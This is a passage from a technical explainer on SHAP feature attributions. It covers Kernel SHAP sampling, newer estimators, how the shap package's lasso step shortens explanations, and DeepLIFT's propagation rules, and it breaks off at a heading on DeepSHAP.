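The kernel gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With 15 features, only 30 of the 32,766 coalitions contain exactly one feature or all but one, but they carry a third of the total weight. Adding the coalitions with two features or all but two brings the count to 240 and the share to just over half.

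The package therefore starts with the smallest and largest coalitions and works inwards. It includes every coalition of a given size if random sampling would probably have used at least that many queries on them anyway. Once a size fails this test, the package uses the remaining queries on random draws. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Shaping Up SHAP* with 15 features and 1,200 queries. The package includes all 240 coalitions with one, two, 13 or 14 features, which leaves 960 queries. That is enough for all 910 coalitions with three or 12 features, but based on their share of the remaining weight, they would get only about 250 queries. The package therefore draws all 960 at random from the coalitions with three to 12 features.

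Including the extremes first also avoids many repeated draws. In a 20-feature simulation by Olsen and Jullum, random sampling took an average of 81 million draws to find every coalition at least once, while the package's procedure took 2.3 million.

When the package draws a random coalition, it also queries the complement, which contains the features that the coalition leaves out. To see why this helps, suppose we query only $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$ and $\{c\}$ in the running example and get 10, 0 and 0. The regression can match all three values exactly by giving 10 to $a$ and nothing to $b$ or $c$. But the attributions have to add up to 16, so the remaining 6 goes to $d$, which the model doesn't use.

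Adding the complements $\{b,c,d\}$, $\{a,c,d\}$ and $\{a,b,d\}$ brings the total to six queries, which is enough for the exact answer. The first pair, $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c,d\}$, has values of 10 and 6, so the attribution of $a$ should exceed the combined attribution of the other three features by 4. Since all four sum to 16, $a$ gets 10. The other two pairs give 3 to $b$ and 3 to $c$, which leaves 0 for $d$.

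Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations*, proved that paired Kernel SHAP is exact if no interaction involves more than two features, as is the case here, and enough distinct pairs are sampled. Most models also have interactions among three or more features, and for those models pairing reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

Olsen and Jullum noticed that when the number of features is even, version 0.46.0 of the package doesn't pair the coalitions that contain exactly half the features. They couldn't tell whether this exception was deliberate.

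### Error from too few queries

The infinite weights guarantee that every Kernel SHAP estimate has the right total, including the wrong answer $(10, 0, 0, 6)$. A user therefore can't tell from the sum whether the individual attributions are accurate.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured the error and split it into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which comes from the random draws. They explained 100 predictions from each of three datasets, with 100 runs per prediction and 256 samples per run. The average bias was zero to four decimal places. The average variance was between 0.0002 and 0.0007 without pairing, and at most 0.0001 with pairing.

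No one had proved that Kernel SHAP was unbiased, so Covert and Lee also built a version that provably is. It was much worse in practice, with variances from 0.0125 to 0.2561 without pairing. They recommend the original because its bias is negligible and it converges faster.

In their experiments, unpaired Kernel SHAP needed on average about 9 times as many samples as the paired version to reach the same accuracy. The ratio was 2.5 on breast cancer data, 7.4 on bank marketing data, and about 13 to 14 on census and credit data.

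In Covert and Lee's experiments, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. They suggest sampling until the largest standard deviation is below some small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. This rule is sensible for the important features, but an estimate may still be mostly noise if the attribution itself is less than 1% of that gap, and a list of 200 attributions can contain many that small.

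The noise can also change which features a short explanation includes. Kelodjou and colleagues explained the same prediction 20 times with identical settings, using a dataset of dried bean varieties. They limited each explanation to four features with the package's optional selection step, and the selected features varied between runs. The lists had a Jaccard coefficient of 0.74, which is the number of features that appear in every list divided by the number that appear in at least one. Identical lists would score 1.

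That number is probably an average over pairs of runs, because two lists of four features score 1 if they match and at most 0.6 if they don't. Lists that differ by a single feature score 3/5, so such differences could account for most of the disagreement. The experiment also used only 200 queries per run, about a tenth of the default for this dataset. It shows that instability can be a problem, but probably overstates it for someone who uses the default.

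Kelodjou and colleagues blame the random draws and propose a version called ST-SHAP that makes fewer of them. It includes every coalition of one size before moving to the next, and draws at random only within the size where the queries run out. With 15 features and 1,200 queries, it includes the 910 coalitions that the package skipped and draws the last 50 from the next size. With exactly 30, 240 or 1,150 queries, it draws nothing at random, so every run gives the same explanation.

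An explanation can be the same on every run and still be wrong. Suppose a model outputs 6 if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all present and 0 otherwise, and again ignores $d$. The Shapley values are $(2, 2, 2, 0)$. If we query only the eight coalitions that contain one feature or three, the regression returns $(2.25, 2.25, 2.25, -0.75)$, which gives the unused feature a negative attribution. This result has no variance, so more runs can't reveal its bias.

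Olsen and Jullum reduce the randomness in a different way. Kernel SHAP weights a randomly drawn coalition by how many times it is drawn, and whether a rare coalition is drawn once or twice is mostly luck. Olsen and Jullum replace the count with its expected value, given that the coalition is drawn at least once. In their experiments on tabular data, their best method needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the shap package for the same accuracy.

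### Newer estimators

Several recent methods keep the regression and try to get more accuracy out of the same number of queries.

Leverage SHAP, by Musco and Witter, changes how often Kernel SHAP samples coalitions of each size. Kernel SHAP samples coalitions in proportion to the Shapley kernel, which Musco and Witter call a heuristic choice. Leverage SHAP instead samples by leverage scores, as recommended in regression theory. These scores measure how much information each coalition adds to the regression that the others don't. Computing them would normally mean going through all $2^M$ coalitions, but Musco and Witter prove that the score of a coalition $S$ is $1/\binom{M}{|S|}$, so every coalition size should be sampled equally often. Leverage SHAP then adjusts the regression weights so that the estimates still converge to the Shapley values.

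They also prove a bound on the error. For a given accuracy, the number of queries needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of features $M$, roughly as $M \log M$. The bound is looser for value functions that are far from linear, and in their tests the error grew with the distance from linearity.

Musco and Witter tested the method on tree models for eight datasets, because exact Shapley values are fast to compute for trees. On average, its squared error was half that of the shap package's Kernel SHAP. It ranged from about 5% of the package's error on California housing data with 8 features to about 75% on a health survey with 79.

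Most of the accuracy still comes from pairing. With ten queries per feature, Leverage SHAP without pairing had a larger average error than the package on seven of the eight datasets and tied on the eighth.

The guarantee covers the total error over all features, and Musco and Witter explain why it can't cover each attribution separately. The Shapley values are all zero if the value function is zero for every coalition, but not if it is nonzero for exactly one. Without knowing anything about the model's structure, we might have to query nearly every coalition to find that one. Sampling therefore can't establish that a feature's Shapley value is exactly zero, even if the estimate is.

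*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds terms for groups of features to the function that the regression fits. Each term has an effect only when all the features in its group are known. After the fit, each group's coefficient is divided equally among its members, as the Shapley value does with interactions. In the running example, a term for $b$ and $c$ together makes the fit exact, and its coefficient of 6 is split into 3 for each.

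They also prove that paired Kernel SHAP gives the same estimates as a regression on the same pairs with a term for every two features. This helps explain why pairing works so well. It also means that PolySHAP can improve on paired Kernel SHAP only by adding terms for groups of three or more features, and there are often too many of these to fit. A model with 60 features has 34,220 groups of three, far more than a few thousand queries can fit, and PolySHAP's gains were modest with 60 or more features.

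Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a more general explanation of pairing. Their starting point is that Shapley values depend only on the differences between coalitions and their complements:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(\bar S)}{2}$$

We can see this by pairing every order of the features with its reverse. If feature $i$ joins $S$ in one order, then in the reverse order it joins all the other features outside $S$. The average of $i$'s two contributions is $v_{\text{odd}}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{\text{odd}}(S)$. The rest of the value function, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, cancels out. When we query each coalition together with its complement, the regression fits these two parts separately, so the part that cancels can't affect the attributions.

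The paper's method, OddSHAP, avoids fitting the irrelevant part. It first fits a set of decision trees to the queried values to find which interactions matter, then runs a regression with only the strongest ones from the odd part. The regression requires at least ten queries per feature. With fewer, OddSHAP takes its estimates directly from the trees.

In tests with 10,000 queries and about 1,000 regression terms, OddSHAP's squared error was at least 6 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's, and 62 times smaller on cancer data. These tests left out a real-estate dataset where the improvement was even larger. The next table shows the errors with about 100 queries per feature, as a percentage of Leverage SHAP's error. PolySHAP includes all groups of up to three features here. A dash marks a missing result.

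| Model or data | Features | PolySHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review classifier | 14 | 104% | 60% |
| Real estate | 15 | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Image classifier | 16 | 109% | 37% |
| Cancer | 30 | 125% | 13% |
| Synthetic (IL60) | 60 | – | 6% |
| Synthetic (CG60) | 60 | – | 25% |
| Health survey | 79 | – | 9% |
| Crime | 101 | – | 17% |

The film review and image classifiers are neural networks, and the others are tree models. OddSHAP beats Leverage SHAP in every row, though by a smaller margin on the two networks. PolySHAP is far better on the real-estate data and slightly worse on the other three datasets where it has a result.

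Leverage SHAP, PolySHAP and OddSHAP are designed to reduce estimation error, not the number of features in an explanation. OddSHAP leaves out most interactions, but it keeps a term for every feature and returns an attribution for each one. The PolySHAP paper comes closest to addressing short explanations, because one of its accuracy measures is how many of the five features with the largest estimates belong in the true top five. A more accurate estimator would help someone who plans to show only the top five. It would not shorten the full list, because better estimates are closer to the exact Shapley values, and few of those are zero.

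## How Kernel SHAP cuts an explanation to a few features

The theorem behind Kernel SHAP sets the complexity penalty to zero, but the shap package adds a penalty back by using a lasso to choose which features to keep. It then fits the regression on those features alone and gives every other feature an attribution of exactly zero. The SHAP documentation calls this procedure a "debiased lasso". No other part of Kernel SHAP shortens an explanation, so if Molnar is right that SHAP can explain with few features, this step is the reason.

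### How a lasso produces zeros

An ordinary regression chooses the coefficients with the smallest squared error. A lasso also charges for the size of the coefficients. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, write it as

$$\hat\beta = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Bigl(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{p} x_{ij}\beta_j\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |\beta_j| \right\}$$

In Kernel SHAP, each row $i$ is a coalition, $x_{ij}$ is 1 if feature $j$ is known, $y_i$ is the coalition's value, and the coefficients $\beta_j$ are the attributions. Each row also has a weight, which the formula leaves out.

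An absolute-value penalty can set a coefficient to exactly zero. For example, if a single coefficient's best unpenalised value is 3, we minimise $(\beta - 3)^2 + \lambda|\beta|$. Moving $\beta$ from 0 to a tiny positive number $\varepsilon$ reduces the squared error by about $6\varepsilon$ but adds a penalty of $\lambda\varepsilon$. If $\lambda$ is 6 or more, the move doesn't lower the total, so the coefficient stays at zero. A squared penalty would add only $\lambda\varepsilon^2$, which is less than the reduction in error when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, so it would shrink the coefficient but never make it exactly zero.

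The lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps. With $\lambda = 2$, the answer in this example is 2 instead of 3. In the running example, $10a + 6bc$, the package's lasso with a moderate penalty gives $(8, 1, 1, 0)$ if we query every coalition. It correctly leaves out $d$, but the other attributions are all 2 too small, and they add up to 10 instead of 16. The "debiasing" step then fits an unpenalised regression on $a$, $b$ and $c$, which returns $(10, 3, 3, 0)$, the exact Shapley values. LIME uses the same two steps.

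### Selecting, refitting and fixing the sum

The refit guarantees that the attributions add up to the right total, but the lasso does not. The usual way to ensure this is to compute one feature's attribution from the others, but in a lasso, the penalty would then not apply to that feature. The package's source code instead enters every coalition into the lasso's data twice, once measured up from the average output and once measured down from the full prediction. With the second copy, a wrong total increases the fitting error but is still possible, and all features are treated alike.

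The package keeps a fixed number of features by using least angle regression, a close relative of the lasso. This method starts with every coefficient at zero and finds the feature most correlated with the outputs. It moves that feature's coefficient until a second feature is equally correlated with what is still unexplained, then moves both coefficients until a third feature is too, and so on. To keep ten features, the package stops after adding the tenth.

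A lasso follows nearly the same path as least angle regression, but it drops a feature if its coefficient returns to zero, as Zhou and colleagues describe. The shap package uses a routine from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.lars_path*, the routine runs least angle regression by default, and the shap package keeps that default. The name "debiased lasso" is therefore slightly inaccurate for this option, though the two methods often choose the same features.

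The package discards the coefficients from this first stage and only remembers which features to keep. For the refit, it returns to the original data, with each coalition in it once and weighted by the Shapley kernel. This time it fixes the total. If the kept features are numbered 1 to $k$ and the total is $\Delta = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the last one gets whatever the others leave:

$$\phi_k = \Delta - \phi_1 - \dots - \phi_{k-1}$$

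Telesens' *Kernel SHAP* (2020) works through the algebra for a version without selection, and it is the same here with fewer columns. Substituting for $\phi_k$ turns each coalition's equation into

$$v(S) - v(\varnothing) - z_k\Delta \approx \sum_{j<k} (z_j - z_k)\,\phi_j$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if the coalition contains feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. A weighted least-squares fit gives the first $k-1$ attributions, and the last one follows.

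Suppose we keep only $a$ and $b$ in the running example. The attribution of $b$ is then 16 minus that of $a$, which leaves one number to estimate. Coalitions with both features or neither don't affect the estimate, because $z_a - z_b$ is zero for them. The four coalitions that contain $a$ but not $b$ all have a value of 10, which gives an estimate of 10 for $a$. The four that contain $b$ but not $a$ have a value of 6 if $c$ is known and 0 if it isn't. Subtracting these values from 16 gives estimates of 10 and 16 for $a$, which average 13. The two groups have equal weight, so $a$ gets 11.5 and $b$ gets the remaining 4.5. The explanation is $(11.5, 4.5, 0, 0)$.

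Efficiency therefore holds however many features the package drops, unless the penalty is so strong that no features are selected. In that case, the package returns zero for every feature, whatever the prediction.

### The l1_reg setting

Users control the selection with an argument called `l1_reg`, which they pass along with the rows they want explained.

| Value of `l1_reg` | Features the package keeps |
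|---|---|
| `"num_features(10)"`, or another number | the first ten to enter |
| `"aic"` or `"bic"` | the set with the best AIC or BIC score |
| a penalty, such as `0.01` | those with a non-zero coefficient at that penalty |
| `"auto"` (deprecated) | the best set by AIC if it has queried less than 20% of the coalitions, otherwise all |
| `0` or `False` | all |

Kernel SHAP selects features with one of three scikit-learn routines. It uses LARS Path for a fixed number of features, LassoLarsIC for the two criteria and Lasso for a set penalty. Red Hat's *Compare the three regularization choices in original repo*, a ticket from developers who were adding this step to their own software, lists all three routines.

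AIC and BIC (the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria) are standard ways to decide how many variables a regression should have. Both balance goodness of fit against a penalty for each coefficient, which is 2 in AIC and the logarithm of the number of rows in BIC. With a few thousand rows, BIC's penalty is about four times as large, so it keeps fewer features. Statisticians developed both criteria for data with random noise. They are only rules of thumb for Kernel SHAP, because its regression has errors mostly where a linear function can't express interactions.

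The effect of a fixed penalty depends on the units of the model's output. If someone changes a model to predict prices in euros instead of thousands of euros, every attribution becomes 1,000 times larger, and the same penalty removes far fewer features.

The default used to be `"auto"`. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, version 0.28.0 deprecated it in January 2019 in favour of eventually keeping ten features. A tutorial for Contextual AI, an explanation toolkit, still shows the package's warning that the default would change in version 0.29, but that version came out in May 2019 without the change. The default became `"num_features(10)"` only in version 0.47.0, in March 2025. The function's documentation records the change, but the release notes for that version don't. The only item under "Breaking changes" is about a bar plot, so someone who upgraded could easily have missed the new default.

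With the current default settings, Kernel SHAP returns 50 numbers per prediction for a 50-feature model, and at least 40 of them are exactly zero. The old default would also have selected features, because 2,148 queries cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{15}$ coalitions. But it used AIC to choose how many to keep, so the number could differ between predictions. To get an attribution for every feature, the user can pass `l1_reg=0`, `l1_reg=False` or `l1_reg="num_features(50)"`.

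The change also affects small models. With the default number of queries, `"auto"` selected features only in models with 14 or more, because 2,074 queries cover about a quarter of the coalitions of 13 features. For up to 11 features the package queries every coalition, so it used to return exact Shapley values. Telesens illustrates the Shapley kernel with a wine dataset that has 11 measurements. For a model that uses all 11, the package still makes enough queries to compute the exact values, but it now drops one measurement and changes the values of the other ten. Models with ten features or fewer aren't affected.

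The package selects features separately for each prediction, and for each output if the model has several. This affects feature rankings made by averaging absolute SHAP values over a dataset. If the package keeps ten features, one that ranks eleventh in every prediction gets an average importance of zero, the same as a feature the model ignores.

Other implementations of Kernel SHAP behave differently. RAPIDS's *KernelExplainer*, a version for graphics processors, still has `"auto"` as its default. The Python package shapiq has no selection option in its Kernel SHAP class. The solver in *utils kernelshap*, part of an R package, uses a least-squares fit that constrains only the total of the values. Even the teaching notebook on Kernel SHAP in the SHAP documentation fits all the features. With 50 features, two people who both report using Kernel SHAP with default settings could therefore get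 explanations of very different lengths simply because their implementations differ.

### Why Lundberg and Lee used a lasso

Lundberg and Lee used the lasso in an experiment that appears in both their 2016 and 2017 papers. They explained a single prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used only 3 of 100. They compared Kernel SHAP (with the lasso) with LIME and with Shapley sampling, which averages a feature's contributions over random orderings of the features. For each number of model runs, they repeated every estimate 200 times and plotted the 10th to 90th percentile range. The 2017 paper shows one feature from each tree, while the 2016 paper shows three, including one that the sparse tree doesn't use.

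Lundberg and Lee found the penalised regression much more accurate than sampling on both trees for the same number of model runs. LIME's estimates differed from the Shapley values even with many runs. Its attributions differed in size for the sparse tree, and some had the opposite sign for the tree with ten features.

The lasso was meant to reduce estimation error here. The sparse tree's exact explanation is already short, with at most three non-zero attributions. An unpenalised regression has to estimate all 100 attributions from a limited number of queries, and it gives some of the credit to the wrong features. If the lasso finds the three features that matter, the refit estimates only their attributions.

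In the running example, querying only $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$ and $\{c\}$ gave $(10, 0, 0, 6)$ earlier. If we knew we could leave $d$ out, the same three queries would give $(12, 2, 2, 0)$. This would reduce the sum of squared errors from 54 to 6.

Lundberg and Lee write in the 2017 paper that the regression improves on earlier estimates "particularly when regularization is added". But their plots show Kernel SHAP only with the lasso, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the lasso and how much from the regression. They also measured accuracy, and by that measure dropping a feature with a non-zero Shapley value is a mistake, so the results don't show whether a short explanation is a good one.

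The old default, `"auto"`, fits this purpose well because it turned the selection off once the package had queried a fifth of the coalitions, when sampling error was less of a concern. The new default keeps the selection on even when there is no sampling error, as in the 11-feature case, where the selection can only shorten the list.

Selecting features can also add errors, because the choice depends on which coalitions the package samples. Zhou and colleagues showed this with LIME. They trained a random forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data and explained one prediction 100 times, using 1,000 random samples and selecting five features each time. LIME selected only three features consistently, and the order in which it selected them varied. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the random samples and partly to the lasso, which is known to select irrelevant features early. Kelodjou's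 group found similar instability when they limited Kernel SHAP to four features.

Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy called S-LIME, which tests each new feature's lead over the runner-up before adding it. If new samples could easily reverse the order, the method calculates how many more samples it needs and starts again. No number of samples will separate two equally important features, so the method also needs a cap on the sample count. The shap package does not test whether the order of features is stable.

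### Where the dropped values go

Even without sampling error, the refit changes the attributions of the features it keeps. If the regression includes every coalition, we can calculate this change exactly.

Let $w$ be any set of attributions with the right total, and let $E(w)$ be the loss in Kernel SHAP's regression. The Shapley values $\phi$ have the lowest loss of all attributions with that total. If we write $w_i = \phi_i + \delta_i$, the differences $\delta_i$ add up to zero, and the terms that are linear in them vanish because $\phi$ is at the minimum. This leaves

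$$E(w) = E(\phi) + \sum_{S} \pi(S) \Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} \delta_i\Bigr)^2$$

When we multiply out the square, each $\delta_i^2$ is multiplied by the total weight of the coalitions that contain $i$, and each product $\delta_i\delta_j$ by the total weight of those that contain both $i$ and $j$. Since the differences add up to zero, the sum of all the products is $-\sum\delta_i^2$. The expression therefore equals $\sum\delta_i^2$ times the weight of the coalitions that contain $i$ but not $j$.

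That weight is easy to find. Of the $\binom{M}{s}$ coalitions with $s$ features, a share of $\frac{s(M-s)}{M(M-1)}$ contains $i$ but not $j$. Together, the coalitions of this size have a weight of $\frac{M-1}{s(M-s)}$. The product is $1/M$ for every size, and there are $M-1$ sizes, so

$$E(w) = E(\phi) + \frac{M-1}{M} \sum_{i} (w_i - \phi_i)^2$$

The loss is its minimum plus a multiple of the squared distance to the Shapley values. In the running example, the minimum is 13.5 and the multiple is three quarters. The explanation $(10, 6, 0, 0)$ differs from the Shapley values $(10, 3, 3, 0)$ by 3 in two places, so the squared distance is 18. The loss is therefore $13.5 + \frac{3}{4} \times 18 = 27$, which matches the value we found before.

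The refit therefore looks for the closest explanation to the Shapley values that has the right total and zeros for the dropped features. If the dropped features have a combined Shapley value of $D$, the $k$ kept features have to absorb it. The squared distance is smallest when they share it equally:

$$w_i = \phi_i + \frac{D}{k}$$

When we keep $a$ and $b$, this gives the same result as before. The Shapley values of the dropped features $c$ and $d$ sum to 3, so $a$ and $b$ each get 1.5 more than their own Shapley values, for 11.5 and 4.5. The loss is 23.625, lower than the 27 for $(10, 6, 0, 0)$.

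But $(10, 6, 0, 0)$ is arguably the better short explanation. Feature $a$ doesn't interact with $c$, but the refit gives it half of $c$'s credit anyway, because the formula doesn't account for which features interact. Worse, $b$ and $c$ play the same role in the model, yet one gets 4.5 and the other gets nothing. When the package has to keep two features, $b$ and $c$ tie for second, so it chooses between them arbitrarily. A lasso with a fixed penalty would keep both or neither.

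The refit can even reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose three features have Shapley values of −6, 5 and 4, for a total of 3. If we keep only the first, which has the largest magnitude, its attribution must equal the total, so it changes from −6 to +3. The feature then appears to be the reason the prediction is above average, even though it lowered the prediction.

We would probably pick that feature if we wanted the one with the largest effect, but the package wouldn't pick it here. With every coalition in the data, the error that its lasso minimises is, apart from a constant,

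$$(M-1)\left[\sum_i (w_i - \phi_i)^2 + \frac{M-2}{M}\Bigl(\Delta - \sum_i w_i\Bigr)^2\right]$$

The first feature to enter is the one with the largest absolute value of $\phi_i + \frac{M-2}{M}\Delta$. The second term arises because each coalition is written into the data twice. For $\phi_i$ values of −6, 5 and 4, the scores are −5, 6 and 5. The package therefore keeps the second feature and reports it as +3, which has the right sign.

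If the third value is 2 instead of 4, the total is 1 and the scores are about −5.7, 5.3 and 2.3. The package now keeps the first feature and reports its Shapley value of −6 as +1. Keeping the second feature, whose value is 5, would have given a lower regression loss. The lasso is a fast way to find a good set of features, but it doesn't always find the best one.

The selection also favours features that push the prediction in the same direction as the total. For an applicant whose predicted risk of default is far above average, the first features selected will probably be ones that raise the risk. A feature that lowers it needs a larger effect to be selected at this stage. The preference weakens as the kept features account for more of the total, so it matters most for very short explanations.

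### Which Shapley properties survive

Efficiency survives because the refit enforces it. The other properties in Shapley's theorem depend on which features the package drops.

In the running example, $b$ and $c$ add the same amount to every coalition but get different attributions, which violates symmetry. This can happen whenever a fixed limit on the number of features keeps one tied feature and drops another.

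Additivity holds as long as we keep the same features, because the refit is then a fixed linear calculation. It fails when the selected features change. If we explain $10a$ and $6bc$ separately with one feature each, we get 10 for $a$ and 6 for $b$. If we explain their sum with two features, we get 11.5 for $a$ and 4.5 for $b$. If we explain the sum with one feature, $a$ gets all 16.

Classifiers with three or more classes have the same problem. Their class probabilities add up to 1, so a feature that makes one class more likely must make others less likely, and its exact Shapley values add up to zero across the classes. The package chooses features for each class separately, so a feature can appear in the explanation of one class and be missing from the others.

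A null feature gets zero if the package drops it. If the package keeps it, it gets an equal share of the dropped features' total attribution, as every other kept feature does. When the regression includes every coalition, a lasso excludes null features as long as the penalty is above zero. With sampled coalitions, the lasso can select one by chance, and the refit then need not give it exactly zero.

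The selection also breaks consistency, since a feature's attribution can fall even though its contributions haven't changed. Suppose we keep two features in the running example and the package happens to keep $a$ and $b$, so $b$ gets 4.5. We then change the model to $10a + 6bc + 0.1c$. Feature $b$ contributes the same as before, but $c$'s Shapley value is now 3.1, more than $b$'s 3. The package therefore keeps $c$ instead of $b$, and $b$'s attribution falls from 4.5 to zero.

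Lundberg and Lee argue that SHAP is better than LIME because LIME's heuristic choices violate efficiency or consistency. When the package cuts a SHAP explanation to a few features, the explanation still satisfies efficiency but no longer satisfies consistency. Their uniqueness theorem doesn't cover such an explanation, so the theorem isn't a reason to prefer a ten-feature SHAP explanation to a ten-feature LIME one.

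### When dropping features does little harm

The examples above deliberately drop large attributions. In practice, the features outside the top ten often have small effects, and then the refit changes little. The refit also preserves the differences between the kept features, because it shifts them all by the same amount. In the running example, $a$ is 7 higher than $b$ both before and after the selection. Someone who only wants to know how much more one listed feature matters than another can rely on the difference between their attributions, at least when sampling error is small.

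Small effects can add up, though. Suppose a model of flat prices has 200 features, and the 190 dropped ones each have a Shapley value of €100 or −€100. If the signs are random, most of these values cancel. Their total is typically around €1,400, which changes each of the ten kept features by about €140. If all 190 are positive, the total is €19,000 and each kept feature gains €1,900. The dropped values therefore have to cancel as well as be small, but features that measure similar things, such as several indicators of a good neighbourhood, may well all have the same sign.

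The other defence of dropping features is that many small attributions are mostly noise. If a feature's Shapley value is 1 and its estimate is typically off by 3, reporting zero is more accurate than reporting the estimate. This is a good reason to drop features when a model has hundreds of them and can be queried only a few thousand times, as with the sparse tree. It is also a reason to use the data to choose how many to drop, as AIC and BIC are meant to do. With a fixed limit of ten, the package drops the eleventh feature whether or not its effect is noise.

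Users can't tell from a shortened explanation which of these situations they are in, because the kept attributions add up to the right total however much of it came from dropped features. To find out, they have to run Kernel SHAP again with `l1_reg=0`, preferably with more queries than the default, and add up the attributions that the short version left out.

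## DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP: passing credit back through a neural network

Kernel SHAP uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it needs thousands of queries to explain one prediction. In the same 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee proposed DeepSHAP, a faster method for neural networks. It starts at the output and uses the network's internal calculations to divide credit for the prediction layer by layer until it reaches the input features. DeepSHAP has no step like Kernel SHAP's lasso, so its explanations usually include almost every feature.

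DeepSHAP adapts an earlier method, DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures). Most later work uses the version of DeepLIFT that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje describe in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017).

### Differences from a baseline

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function is ReLU, which returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise.

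One way to measure a feature's importance is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when we change the feature slightly. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. Their example is a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, up to a maximum of 1. If both inputs are 1, their sum is 2, so the output stays at 1 whether we change one input slightly or set it to 0. Gradients and methods that remove one feature at a time would therefore give both inputs zero importance.

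DeepLIFT avoids this by comparing the input with a baseline. It runs the network on both and records how much the value of each neuron differs between the two runs. It then divides the difference in the output, $\Delta t$, among the features:

$$\sum_i C_i = \Delta t$$

Here $C_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. The DeepLIFT paper calls this property "summation-to-delta", and it is the same as efficiency with a single baseline. If the baseline for both inputs is 0, the output in the example rises from 0 to 1, and DeepLIFT gives each input 0.5, which is also its exact Shapley value.

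### Multipliers and the chain rule

DeepLIFT calculates the contributions with multipliers. The multiplier from a neuron $x$ to a later neuron $t$ is the contribution of $x$ per unit of its difference from the baseline:

$$m_{x \to t} = \frac{C_{x \to t}}{\Delta x}$$

A multiplier is similar to a gradient, but it describes the whole step from the baseline to the input instead of a tiny change. Multipliers also combine as gradients do. If $x$ affects $z$ through several neurons $y_j$, we multiply along each path and add up the paths:

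$$m_{x \to z} = \sum_j m_{x \to y_j}\, m_{y_j \to z}$$

We therefore only need a rule for each type of layer. One backward pass through the network then gives the contributions of all the features.

The Linear rule covers weighted sums and uses each input's weight as its multiplier. The Rescale rule covers activation functions with one input and uses the change in output divided by the change in input, $\Delta y / \Delta x$. If $\Delta x$ is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

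The capped sum shows how the rules work together. The network computes $h = \text{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$ and outputs $1 - h$. Between the baseline and the input, the value entering the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, and the value leaving it falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore $(-1)/(-2) = 1/2$. The weights before and after it are both −1, so the multiplier from each input to the output is $(-1) \times \frac{1}{2} \times (-1) = \frac{1}{2}$. Each input is 1 above its baseline, so each gets 0.5.

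### When positive and negative inputs cancel

The Rescale rule is less accurate when some inputs raise a neuron's activation and others lower it. For example, suppose a network has a single neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$, with an input of $(2, 1, 2)$ and a baseline of zero. The sum inside the ReLU and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1, and the Rescale rule gives the three features attributions of 2, 1 and −2.

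These numbers are the same as they would be without the ReLU. But the ReLU limits how much $x_3$ can lower the output. If $x_3$ is the first feature to become known, the sum falls to −2 but the output stays at 0. The exact Shapley values account for such cases, so $x_3$ gets only −1.17.

The DeepLIFT paper introduced the RevealCancel rule to get closer to the Shapley values. It splits the change in the neuron's input into a positive part, $\Delta x^+$, and a negative part, $\Delta x^-$. It then treats the two parts as players in a game and averages over the two orders in which they can join. The positive part gets

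$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the activation function and $x^0$ is its input at the baseline. The formula for the negative part swaps the plus and minus signs on the deltas.

In the example, the positive part is 3 and the negative part is −2. Adding the positive part raises the output from 0 to 3 if it comes first and from 0 to 1 if it comes second. It therefore gets the average, 2. Adding the negative part changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by −2 if it comes second, so it gets −1. RevealCancel then divides the positive part's 2 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in proportion to their sizes.

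| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| RevealCancel | 1.33 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.33 | 0.83 | −1.17 |

RevealCancel is much closer to the Shapley values, but it isn't exact because it always adds $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the same time. The Shapley values also average over orders in which $x_3$ comes between them.

The Rescale rule can give zero credit to a feature that matters. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, $\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \text{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$. If the inputs are 5 and 3 and both baselines are 0, the output is 3. The Rescale rule credits the full 3 to the second input and nothing to the first, although setting either input to 0 would make the output 0. RevealCancel gives each input 1.5, which is its exact Shapley value.

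RevealCancel isn't always better, though. If a neuron's input matters only above a threshold, smaller inputs may just be noise. The Rescale rule gives them no credit when the neuron's output doesn't change, but RevealCancel may still give them some. The DeepLIFT paper tested this on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters containing short inserted patterns called motifs. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether two particular motifs both appeared. The Rescale rule sometimes missed the relevance of one motif, while RevealCancel found it but produced noisier scores. The best results came from using Rescale in the early layers that detect motifs and RevealCancel in the later layer that combines them.

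### DeepSHAP in 2017

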